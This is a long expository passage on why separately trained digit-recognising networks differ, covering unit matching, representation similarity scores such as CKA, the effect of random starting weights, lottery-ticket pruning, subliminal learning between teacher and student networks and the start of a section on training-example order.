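Narrow networks are the most important exception for small digit-recognising networks. Ainsworth and colleagues list insufficient width among the known failures, along with fully connected MNIST networks trained by plain gradient descent with too low a learning rate. On CIFAR-10, networks of ordinary width still had a barrier after matching, and it fell to zero only when the layers were much wider. The result for layers of 512 units may therefore not apply to Sanderson's layers of 16.

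Narrow networks may fail because the matching methods miss an order that works, or because the networks differ in ways that no order can fix, and it is hard to tell which. Greater width doesn't always help. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to imitate another network. As the width increased, the barrier after reordering fell, rose and then fell again.

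A barrier can also remain when the pairing is good but the paired units aren't identical. Suppose the weighted sums of two paired units each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. After the weights are averaged, the new unit's sum has a variance of 0.75. This loss can build up from layer to layer, leaving later layers with much weaker signals than they received in training. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that found this collapse in networks after their units were paired, and proposed rescaling the activations to repair it.

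Matching networks two at a time also doesn't guarantee a common order of units for a whole group. Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. It was much higher than when they matched A and B directly, although it fell as the networks became wider. If every run learned the same units, matching through C should pair the units of A and B in the same way as matching them directly. The average of five MNIST networks suggests that wide digit networks come closer to having a common order. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes a method that aligns a whole group of networks at once, without choosing one as the reference.

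### Matching without shared features

Ainsworth and colleagues base activation matching on the intuition that two networks must learn similar features to do the same task. The method doesn't test this intuition, because it returns the best available pairing of units even if none of them correspond.

The disappearance of the barrier isn't proof of shared features either. Imagine two networks with one wide hidden layer of ReLU units. Network A uses only the odd-numbered units and network B only the even-numbered ones, and all weights and biases of the unused units are 0. Leave out the output biases for simplicity. Halfway between the networks, every unit has half of its original incoming weights and half of its original outgoing weights, so it contributes a quarter of what it did before. The ten outputs are then

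¼ × (outputs of A + outputs of B)

When both networks classify an image correctly, the combined answer is also correct, because the same digit has the largest output in both. On other images, the combined answer is often at least as good as either network's own. The error barrier could therefore be absent even if network A used stroke detectors and network B used whole-digit templates.

Trained networks don't divide up their units this neatly, but very wide ones can behave similarly. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that the barrier between sufficiently wide networks can be close to zero with or without reordering their units. At that width, a near-zero barrier after matching isn't evidence that the paired units compute the same thing.

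In narrower networks, the effect of matching is better evidence that the paired units are related, since averaging unrelated units usually does harm. But this evidence is mostly about the units that matter to the outputs. If two paired units have tiny outgoing weights, one could respond to a stroke and the other to static, and the barrier would hardly change. To find out whether paired units respond to the same thing, researchers have to compare their activations. Comparing activations can also measure how similar whole networks are.

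## What it means for two networks to represent digits in the same way

Comparing activations means comparing two tables, one for a hidden layer of each network, with a row for every image and a column for every unit. The tables can be "the same" in at least four senses:

| Sense | Two layers are the same if | Differences that don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Matching units | each unit in A has its own counterpart in B, and their activations rise and fall together | the order of the units, and the scale and average of each one |
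| Matching small groups | the units fall into small groups, and weighted sums of each group reproduce its counterpart | also how a group divides its work among its units |
| Same space | each unit in A is a weighted sum of units in B, and the reverse | any mixing or stretching, across the whole layer |
| Same arrangement | images that are close together in A are close in B, and distant ones are distant | rotations of the whole layer, and its overall scale |

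Layers with matching units also match in small groups, and layers that match in small groups span the same space. Layers that arrange the images identically also span the same space, but layers with matching units can arrange the images differently. This is because matching units can differ in scale, and a unit with a larger scale pushes images further apart.

### Two units and their mixtures

Suppose network A has two independent units, u and v, each with a variance of 1. Network B has units p = (u + v)/√2 and q = (u − v)/√2. Four images are enough to compare the networks. The activations below are deviations from each unit's average, so they can be negative.

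| Image | u | v | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Every correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B is 0.71 or −0.71, so neither of A's units has a good counterpart in B. But B's two units can be computed exactly from A's two units together: u = (p + q)/√2 and v = (p − q)/√2. The images also form a square with sides of length 2 in both networks, and B only rotates and mirrors it. The loop-and-stem networks described earlier were related in the same way, apart from a difference in scale.

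Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, gives arrangement a score from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it as a way to compare networks. To calculate the linear version, subtract each unit's average from its column and call the resulting tables X and Y. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Apart from a constant that cancels, the entries of XᵀY are the covariances between A's units and B's units. The top of the fraction is therefore the sum of all the squared covariances between the networks, and the bottom does the same within each network.

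In the example, the four covariances between A's units and B's units are each 0.71 or −0.71, so their squares are 0.5 each and add up to 2. Within A, the variances are 1 and 1 and the covariance of u and v is 0, so the squares again add up to 2, and the same is true of B. CKA is therefore 2/(√2 × √2) = 1, the highest possible score, even though no unit in A matches a unit in B.

### How scale affects the score

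A few directions with high variance can dominate CKA. Suppose two layers of 21 units share one unit with a variance of 100, and the other 20 units in each layer have a variance of 1 and nothing in common with any other unit. CKA is

100² / (100² + 20 × 1²) = 0.998

although 20 of the 21 units are unrelated. The shared unit's activations vary only ten times as much as the others', but CKA squares the variances, so this unit counts 10,000 times as much as any other. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) states the general point, that linear CKA depends on the singular values of both representations. These measure how widely the activations spread along each direction.

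The opposite error is possible too. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the network's function unchanged but can lower CKA. If A's units are u and v from the example and B's are 10u and v, every unit has a perfectly correlated counterpart, but CKA is

(10² + 1²) / (√2 × √(100² + 1²)) = 0.71

So CKA can be almost 1 when most units are unrelated, and well below 1 when all of them match.

Measures of the third sense avoid this problem. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums in the two layers that correlate as strongly as possible, and it gives 10u and v a perfect score. But with 128 independent units and only 100 images, some weighted sum of the units can reproduce any 100 values, so two unrelated layers appear to span the same space. CCA also gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021)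 describes a test of whether a measure can match a layer in one network to the same layer in a copy trained from a different start. CKA could do this, but CCA and two of its variants could not.

### Three comparisons across random starts

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues looked for matching units in four networks trained from different random starts. The networks shared a design much like AlexNet's and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For every unit in one network, the researchers found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

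Some first-layer units had nearly perfect counterparts, while for others the best correlation was about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

In this search, several units could have the same counterpart. When Li and colleagues required a different partner for every unit, most of the good pairs did not change, but some of the others became much worse. They suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six has to be paired with a unit that is almost unrelated to it.

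They also looked for small groups of units by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 of the 96 units were enough to predict a unit in the first layer, and 2.5 of the 256 were enough in the second. In the second layer, the penalty increased the error only from 0.372 to 0.392.

But the second layer's error was already large without a penalty, at 0.372. With the strongest penalty, which should remove nearly all the weights, the error was about 0.5 in every layer. If 0.5 is roughly the error from using no units to predict, then even without a penalty about three quarters of the variation in the second layer remained unexplained, compared with about a third in the first. So although a few units predict a second-layer unit nearly as well as the whole layer does, even the whole layer predicts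 it poorly.

In the deeper layers the predictions were poor with any penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed or the fitting had failed. The fourth layer shows some sign of a fitting problem. Its error fell from 0.478 with no penalty to 0.423 with a light one, although a sum fitted without a penalty should match the same data at least as well as a sum fitted with one.

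Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, set a stricter test for groups. A group in A matches a group in B if weighted sums of either group reproduce every unit in the other, with an error of at most ε times the length of that unit's list of activations. To find the largest match, a program does the following:

1. Start with all the units of the layer in both networks.
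2. Remove any unit in A that the remaining units in B can't reproduce closely enough.
3. Remove any unit in B that the remaining units in A can't reproduce closely enough.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The similarity is the share of units left. Wang and colleagues also searched for simple matches, which can't be broken down into smaller ones. In the earlier example, u and v form a simple match with p and q. No single unit matches another unless ε is at least 0.71.

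They applied the test to VGG networks and to ResNets, another family of convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five random starts for each experiment. The similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, but even there they found very few small simple matches. They concluded that almost no single units or small groups learn similar representations. This result is much more negative than that of Li and colleagues, who found small groups in common.

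Only the third comparison used digits. Yeom and Lee (2025), in *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks*, trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST from different random starts, each with four hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and compared them in five pairs. They did the same with small convolutional networks. CKA on the test images stayed between 0.9 and 1 in the third and fourth hidden layers throughout training. Fully connected and convolutional networks were also very similar to each other in the fourth layer, with an average CKA of 0.94.

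However, the fully connected networks didn't behave identically. On 2.2% of the test images (about 220), one network in a pair was right and the other was wrong.

### How all three results can be true

Imagine two layers of 100 units each and ten uncorrelated signals, which could be one for each digit. In both layers, ten units carry each signal. Every unit has a variance of 1, of which 0.75 comes from its signal and 0.25 is private variation that it shares with no other unit. The three methods give very different answers:

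- **Pairing units.** Every unit has a counterpart with a correlation of 0.75, well above 0.5.
- **Matching groups.** The best weighted sum of all 100 units in the other layer leaves an error of 52% of a unit's length. With ε set to 0.5, the program removes every unit and the similarity is 0.
- **CKA.** The score is 562.5/606.25, or 0.93.

CKA is high because each signal contributes to 100 pairs of units, ten in one network times ten in the other, while a unit's private variation contributes only to its own variance. The group test is zero because it requires the other network to reproduce every unit's activity in detail, including the private part, which it cannot do.

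The thresholds also explain some of the disagreement between Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. If activations are measured from their averages, predicting a unit from a counterpart with a correlation of 0.5 leaves an error of √(1 − 0.5²), or 87% of the unit's length. A pair that just passes Li and colleagues' test therefore fails Wang and colleagues' test by a wide margin. The two studies' results are fairly close in the deeper layers. Li and colleagues found no counterpart above 0.5 for 92% of the units in the fourth layer, and Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity in most deep layers.

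The depth of the layers measured also matters for the result on digits. Yeom and Lee measured the last two hidden layers, and Wang and colleagues also sometimes found high similarity near the output. Wang and colleagues think this similarity simply follows from accuracy, because two accurate networks must give similar outputs and the layers just before the output have to make that possible.

That explanation isn't sufficient for MNIST. Yeom and Lee also trained graph metanetworks, which classify a digit from the weights of a small network that stores it, instead of from its pixels. These got 95.9% of digits right, compared with 96.1% for the fully connected networks, which Yeom and Lee had stopped training early for a fair comparison. Yet CKA between the two types was only 0.42 in the last hidden layer. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar arrangements, so part of the agreement between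 ordinary networks may come from the pixels they all receive.

### What to compare a score with

A score of 0.9 means little without knowing what unrelated layers would score. One way to get a baseline is to shuffle the order of the images in one table, so that the row for a 3 in network A might sit beside the row for a 7 in network B. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence between the tables but does not change the other properties of either one.

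Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a correction. They shuffle a few hundred times, calculate the score each time, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the score is below τ. If two layers score 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is only 0.2. For CKA, the results agree closely with the correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which is specific to that score.

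The correction matters most when a layer has many units and the researchers use few images. Gröger and colleagues show that the CKA of unrelated layers grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of units to images. Taking the highest CKA over many pairs of layers raises the score further, so deeper networks can look more alike just because they have more pairs to compare.

They used the correction to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores did not systematically increase with model size.

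The researchers got a different result when they compared nearest neighbours. For each input, they listed the ten nearest other inputs in each network and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. The correlation between this overlap and capability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after it. As capability increased, the models shared more neighbours, but the distances between neighbours did not become more similar. The apparent convergence therefore depends on the measure, although every pair of models was more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap.

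*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions against reading this as only a contrast between local and global similarity. The measures also differ in their inputs, since neighbour overlap uses only which items are neighbours, while CKA uses the numerical similarities between them.

Gröger and colleagues didn't compare restarts of one small network, and shuffling would hardly change the result on digits. With 128 units and 10,000 test images, unrelated layers should have a CKA of about 128/10,000, or 0.01, so chance can't account for scores above 0.9.

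Shuffling tests only whether the two layers are related at all. Two networks that receive the same digits will be related even if training taught them nothing in common, so a second baseline should come from untrained networks. If each of m first-layer units has random weights with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/m, the squared differences between the units' weighted sums for any two images add up, on average, to the squared distance between the images in pixels. The total typically deviates from this average by a fraction √(2/m), which is about 12.5% for 128 units and 35% for 16. Two wide untrained layers therefore roughly preserve the distances between images, at least before the ReLU, and so they resemble each other.

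Wang and colleagues found some similarity between untrained networks, which they attribute to both networks drawing their weights from the same distribution. Gröger and colleagues sent the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But their inputs were random numbers, whereas digits form groups of similar images, and a random layer can preserve those groups. Yeom and Lee report neither kind of baseline, so it is hard to say how much of their 0.9 comes from training.

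Another approach is to remove the influence of the inputs from the score, which *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) does for CKA by regression. On five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations, the corrected score still showed consistent relationships between the layers of different networks. This suggests that the agreement isn't only due to the inputs, at least for small photographs.

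Neighbour overlap could be a useful additional measure on MNIST because it can detect similarities between networks beyond their grouping of images by digit. There are about 1,000 test images of each digit. If two networks grouped the images perfectly by digit but arranged each group independently, the ten nearest neighbours of a 4 would all be 4s in both networks, but the two lists would share only about 1% of their entries. CKA could still be close to 1. A much higher overlap would mean that the networks also arrange images of the same digit similarly, for example by whether a 4 has an open top. Untrained networks would again be needed for comparison.

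### Reading individual units

Someone who wants to name individual units needs the first sense of sameness. If unit 7 in network A responds to a stroke on the left and network B only spans the same space, some weighted sum of B's units also responds to that stroke, but the sum may involve all 128 of them. If the networks match in small groups, the sum needs only a few units. In the example with u and v, a name for u would apply in network B to (p + q)/√2, not to p or q alone.

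A high CKA guarantees even less, because the stroke may belong to one of A's low-variance directions, like the 20 unrelated units in the comparison that scored 0.998, and have no equivalent in B. CKA may be the better choice for other questions, such as whether two networks confuse the same digits or treat the same images as unusual. For these, the arrangement of the images is more relevant than what any one unit computes.

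Li and colleagues argue that a unit with a good one-to-one match in other networks must be important or independent enough to be more than an arbitrary axis of a shared space. None of the three comparisons tested this on digits, but a fairly simple experiment could. A program would pair the units of two MNIST networks by their correlations on the test images, then apply a random rotation to one of the layers and pair them again. The rotation doesn't change CKA, so if the correlations between paired units fell sharply, the networks would have individual units in common as well as a similar arrangement of the images. If the correlations stayed about the same, a name for a unit in one network would be of little use for describing any single unit in the other.

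## What the random starting weights decide

Two runs of the same program first differ in their random starting weights. Starting every weight at the same value would remove this difference, but the hidden units would then stay identical throughout training, and a layer of 16 units would be no more useful than one.

### Why the start has to be random

Take two units in the same hidden layer with equal incoming weights, equal biases and equal outgoing weights.

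1. On every image, the two units have the same activation h.
2. The rate for an outgoing weight is h times a factor that belongs to the unit it feeds, so the outgoing weights of both units change by the same amount.
3. The rate for an incoming weight is the pixel's brightness times a factor that depends on the slope of the squeezing function and on the outgoing weights. These are equal too, so the incoming weights also change equally.
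4. The units are still identical after the step, and the same argument applies to the next one.

With ReLU units, starting every weight and bias at zero is even worse. Every hidden activation is then 0, and so is every gradient except those for the output biases. The network can therefore learn only how common each digit is.

Random starting weights make the units slightly different, and training can enlarge the difference. Suppose a network has one input, which is always 1, two hidden units with no squeezing function, and a target output of 1. Unit 1 starts with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 0.02, and unit 2 starts with 0.01 for both. Each gradient step multiplies all four weights by the same factor, 1 + 2η(1 − output), so unit 1's weights stay twice as large as unit 2's. The output reaches 1 when the weights are about 0.89 and 0.45, at which point unit 1 supplies 80% of the output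 and unit 2 supplies 20%. If the starting values were swapped, unit 2 would supply the 80%.

Something similar may happen in real networks, where units compete over many features at once. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, suggest that some groups of weights happen to start out slightly better suited to a feature, and that training increases this advantage a little at every step until they become the network's best detectors for it. They compare this to the effect of birth month on success in sport. As evidence, they report that weights with large starting values tended to grow larger and keep their sign. This fits their explanation, but they didn't test whether an early advantage on a particular feature predicts which unit ends up detecting it.

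### How far the weights move

Jesus and colleagues also measured how far weights travel. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 ReLU units each, on MNIST and two other sets of images, often for 1,000 epochs. Their measure of distance is

√(average of (current weight − starting weight)²)

Narrow networks that learned poorly kept drifting away from their starting weights, while wide networks reached a very low loss even though their weights barely changed. The wider the network, the less each weight had to change to reach a given loss.

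A rough calculation shows why width matters. Suppose n hidden units feed one output, all have activations near 1, and their outgoing weights start at a typical size of 1/√n. To raise the output by 1, training can raise every outgoing weight by 1/n. As a fraction of the starting size this is

(1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n

or 25% for 16 units and about 3% for 1,024. Reading digits takes more than raising one output by 1, so real changes are larger, but wide layers still have more weights to share the work.

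When training changes the weights only slightly, the starting weights remain visible in the trained ones. If the changes are unrelated to the starting weights and have r times their standard deviation, the correlation between a unit's starting picture and its trained picture is 1/√(1 + r²). This is 0.97 for r = 0.25, where the trained picture is almost the same static as the starting one, and falls to 0.32 for r = 3.

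To make traces of the starting weights easy to see, Jesus and colleagues took a network with two layers of 512 units and set some of the starting weights between the layers to zero, so that a drawing of the rest looked like an "a". After 1,000 epochs of training on HASYv2, a collection of 369 kinds of handwritten symbol, the letter was still legible. The network reached about the same loss as networks without a letter. In a network with 256 units per layer, the letter disappeared when the loss jumped late in training. They saw no such breakdown on MNIST.

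Very wide networks change so little that a straight-line approximation describes them well. The approximation keeps the rates at their starting values throughout training:

output ≈ starting output + Σ (rate at the start) × (change in the weight)

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units behaved much like its linear approximation when both learned to classify MNIST. To the extent that the approximation holds, the network learns mostly by combining the random features it started with, rather than by developing new ones such as stroke detectors.

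Sanderson's layers of 16 units are near the narrow end of the range that Jesus and colleagues tested, so his weights probably moved much further during training than those of wider networks. The starting weights may therefore have left fewer traces in the pictures, except at the pixels that are always blank. They could still have determined which unit ended up with which role.

### Putting the starting values back

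Distance alone doesn't show how much a network depends on its start. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested this dependence directly in an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 256 units. After training, they replaced the weights of one layer and left the rest alone. They used two kinds of replacement:

- **New random values.** Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, whichever layer they replaced.
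- **The layer's own starting values.** Accuracy again collapsed when they reset the first layer, but the network still worked well when they reset any later one.

Both replacements are random numbers from the same distribution, and neither contains anything the layer learned from the digits. The original starting weights work because the rest of the network trained alongside them. With those weights, a second-layer unit computes a random mixture of first-layer activations, and later layers have adapted to that particular mixture, which would be useless in a different network.

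Sanderson hoped that second-layer units would detect loops and other large parts, but in a wide network they may have no reason to. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting the later layers to their starting weights did less harm as the network grew wider. They suggest that a wide network can do the task with its first layer while the later layers mix that layer's outputs randomly. This probably doesn't explain Sanderson's result, because his network is narrow, and in narrow networks every layer seems to matter.

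The test resets one layer at a time, and a network may cope less well when several are reset together. In a much deeper network, a 152-layer ResNet, accuracy was poor when all the layers that could be reset individually were reset at once. The distance a layer's weights had moved during training also did not clearly predict whether Zhang and colleagues could reset it without much loss of accuracy.

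### A small network inside a larger one

Pruning provides another test of the starting values. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used a fully connected MNIST network with about 266,000 weights, the number for hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. Their procedure was:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
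3. Permanently remove the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Return the surviving weights to their saved starting values, and train again.
5. Repeat until only a small fraction of the weights is left.

Each round keeps 80% of the weights, so 15 rounds leave 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. That is roughly 9,300 weights. The researchers compared this small network with two alternatives of the same size:

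| Network | Connections | Starting values | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | all | random | 98.3% |
| Pruned | chosen by the procedure | original | 98.2% |
| Pruned, new start | chosen by the procedure | newly drawn | 97.5% |
| Randomly pruned | chosen at random | original | 96.7% |

Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, a large random network contains a small one that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone. On MNIST, the small network left after pruning does this, but only from its original starting weights. With new ones, it makes about 70 more errors on the 10,000 test images. The starting weights therefore matter, but the choice of connections seems to matter more, since choosing connections at random adds about 150 errors.

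The pruning procedure chooses which connections to keep after training from one particular start, so it is bound to favour those that this start suited. If weights that start large also tend to stay large, as Jesus and colleagues found, the connections it keeps probably began with larger weights than a new random draw would give them. The pruned network's advantage might come partly from the size and sign of its starting weights, without each value having to be exact.

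A full network doesn't need a lucky seed, because with 266,000 weights, some connections will have good starting values under almost any seed. Changing the seed changes which connections those are, but accuracy stays nearly the same. Even the pruned network gets 97.5% of digits right from new starting values, so the original values help but aren't necessary for learning to read digits.

Reusing the original starting weights doesn't always help larger pruned networks. In standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, pruned networks reached 90.9% accuracy with the original weights and 91.0% with new ones, while the full network reached 93.7%. Frankle and colleagues also found no benefit in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These results agreed with earlier reports that the method failed in harder settings. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the benefit returned when the learning rate was lower or was raised gradually at the beginning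 of training.

They also made the method work with ordinary learning rates by returning the surviving weights to values saved early in training, rather than to the random start. For VGG-16, 1,000 steps were enough, or 1.6% of the full training run. So in larger networks, the random start alone doesn't determine which small network will succeed. A short period of training has to come first, and its outcome also depends on the order of the examples.

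### Learning digits from noise

The clearest evidence that a network's internal numbers depend on its start comes from an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses two networks, a teacher and a student, with the same starting weights. Each has the usual ten digit outputs and a few extra ones, called auxiliary outputs, which stand for nothing. The steps are:

1. Train the teacher on labelled digits, with a loss that ignores the auxiliary outputs. They change anyway, because they receive the same hidden activations as the digit outputs.
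2. Give both networks images of random noise, and train the student to produce the same auxiliary outputs as the teacher.
3. Test the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

During training, the student receives no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs. Yet a student that copied three auxiliary outputs classified more than 50% of the MNIST test images correctly, according to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning.

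Kitkana and Arora (2026) reproduced the effect in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using 100 seeds and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and three auxiliary outputs. The students' average accuracy was 55.3%. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%, and even the worst student did much better than random guessing. The size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the seed, which set the noise images and the split of the training data as well as the starting weights.

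In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) added the most important control, a student with different starting weights from its teacher. Their networks had one hidden layer of 100 units, plus 20 auxiliary outputs, and the teacher got 96.4% of test digits right.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same start, with only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |
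| Same start, with only the weights to the auxiliary outputs trained | 8.37% |
| Different start from the teacher | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

A student with different starting weights did no better than random guessing. Li and colleagues give a single figure for each of these conditions, but a gap of 65 percentage points is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

The weights from the student's hidden units to its digit outputs never change during training. The loss depends only on the auxiliary outputs, so its gradient with respect to those weights is 0. The student still reads three quarters of all digits correctly, because its hidden units have changed to suit these random starting weights.

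This is the sense in which a network's start fixes part of what its internal numbers mean. An auxiliary output of 0.7 on a noise image has no general connection with 4s or 9s. For a student with the same start, matching that number moves the hidden units in a direction that its digit outputs can use. For a student with a different start, matching the same number moves them in some other direction. (The two networks don't need the same numbering of units, because renumbering the teacher's units wouldn't change the outputs that the student copies.)

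The different-start student's failure is compatible with the high CKA scores between separately trained digit networks. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change its CKA scores, but it can stop the output weights from working. Two networks can therefore arrange the digits in much the same way while each has output weights that work only with its own activations. The 9.52% also measures only how well the hidden layer suits one set of random output weights. A newly trained output layer might classify digits quite well from the same hidden units.

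### Why one step works

Li and colleagues start their derivation with a single training step, and a simplified version needs only two lists. Let r be the list of rates at which one digit output changes with each weight, for some image of a digit. Let q be the same kind of list for one auxiliary output on a noise image. Both are calculated at the shared starting weights.

1. The teacher takes a step that raises the digit output. Its weights change by s × r, where s sets the size of the step.
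2. This changes the teacher's auxiliary output on the noise image by s × (r · q), where r · q is the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. The student's auxiliary output is now off by that amount. A step to correct it changes the student's weights by t × s × (r · q) × q, where t sets the size of the student's step.
4. The student's digit output therefore changes by t × s × (r · q)².

Because a square can't be negative, copying the teacher's auxiliary output, whether it rose or fell, either moves the student's digit output in the same direction as the teacher's or leaves it unchanged.

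The square appears because the same two lists describe both networks. If the student starts from different weights, it has its own lists, so the result is a product of two different numbers and can be positive or negative. To compare the two cases using only two weights, let r be (1, 0.5) for both networks, with s = 0.1 and t = 1.

| q for the teacher | q for the student | Change in the teacher's auxiliary output | Change in the student's digit output |
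|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | +0.02 | +0.004 |
| (0.2, −0.8) | (0.2, −0.8) | −0.02 | +0.004 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.2, −0.8) | +0.02 | −0.004 |

In the last row, the student copies the teacher's change, but its digit output moves the wrong way. A real student with different starting weights also has auxiliary outputs that differ from the teacher's before either network is trained, and most of its training goes into removing that difference.

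For several outputs, the change in the student's digit outputs is

−t × s × M Mᵀ g

Here M is a table of the products r · q, with a row for each digit output and a column for each auxiliary output. The list g gives the rate at which the teacher's loss rises with each digit output. The student's loss on that digit then changes by −t × s × |Mᵀg|², which again is never positive.

The formula fits the other rows of the control experiment. Digit outputs and auxiliary outputs have separate weights in the last layer, so only the hidden layer's weights contribute to r · q. Freezing the hidden layer should therefore stop the transfer, and it did. The formula also implies that too few auxiliary outputs will limit what the student can learn, because each one adds only one column to M. In the experiments, accuracy rose sharply between one auxiliary output and about ten, then levelled off. The best students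 reached about 83%.

The student learned less from real digits than from noise, and less still from an input that was the same grey everywhere. Li and colleagues argue that digits vary in relatively few directions, while noise varies in all of them, so it is more likely to give products r · q that aren't close to zero.

### What happens over many steps

Real training takes thousands of steps on thousands of images, so the guarantee no longer fully holds. Li and colleagues split the effect of each student step into three parts. The first is still a square, so it always helps. The second arises because the rates change as the weights change. The third comes from the other images the teacher trained on. The second and third can push the student's digit outputs either way, and in any one step they may outweigh the first.

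Li and colleagues argue that the harmful and helpful pushes average out over time, leaving the part that always helps. This is plausible for wide networks, whose rates change slowly, but they assume it rather than prove it. As evidence, they tracked a student over 1,500 steps and found a noisy but consistently positive push towards the right answers. With different starting weights, the push stayed close to zero.

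Kitkana and Arora tested the same idea by intervening in training. At each step, they compared the student's actual gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit outputs, which they calculated from labelled digits. The cosine of the angle between the two was positive on 78% of the steps, but it averaged only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. They then removed the shared component whenever it was positive. The student copied the auxiliary outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55.3% to 10.1%.

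That is strong evidence that this tiny agreement causes the learning. It doesn't confirm every part of the formula, since any cause of the agreement would have produced the same result. A milder intervention, which held the student's auxiliary outputs close to their starting values early in training, reduced the accuracy only to 49.0%.

Blank and colleagues found that the effect also appears with plain gradient steps, so it doesn't depend on Adam, the more elaborate method the other two groups used. They also found that it disappears if the student can change only its biases, the fixed amounts added to each unit's sum. For the effect to appear, the student has to change how its units combine the pixels.

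### Related results in language models

Cloud and colleagues devised the digit experiment to illustrate a similar effect in language models. A model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a copy of that model trained on those lists starts naming cats as its favourite animal. Blank and colleagues found that training on the lists raised the share of answers naming cats from 2.0% to 67.7% in one 7-billion-weight model. When they trained models of other sizes from the same family on the same lists, the share changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

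These failures resemble the different-start control on MNIST, but they are a less direct test because the shared start in a language model is a fully trained model, and models of different sizes differ in much more than their random starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked at the role of randomness more directly by adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student before the experiment. The transferred preference became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Shared random structure therefore seems to help carry the signal, although Hadley and Gultepe say it may not be the only thing that does.

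The explanation for digit networks may be incomplete for language models. Blank and colleagues found that their language models acquired the preference with Adam but not with plain gradient steps, although plain gradient steps are enough on MNIST. They trace most of the effect in language models to one fixed direction that training adds to the activations. In their test with biases, they tried to find the same mechanism in the digit network and failed.

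## What the order of the training examples decides

Two runs with identical starting weights can still end differently, because the order of the examples also affects training. "Order" can mean three things here:

- **The shuffle.** The program puts the images in a new random order for each epoch.
- **The sequence.** A person can choose to teach some digits first and others later.
- **The order of addition.** A batch's gradient is a sum over its images, and the hardware may add the terms in a different order each time.

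The seed fixes the order of the training examples but not the order in which the computer adds numbers, so two runs with the same code and seed can still differ.

### Runs that differ with the same seed

Computers usually store a weight to about seven significant digits and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

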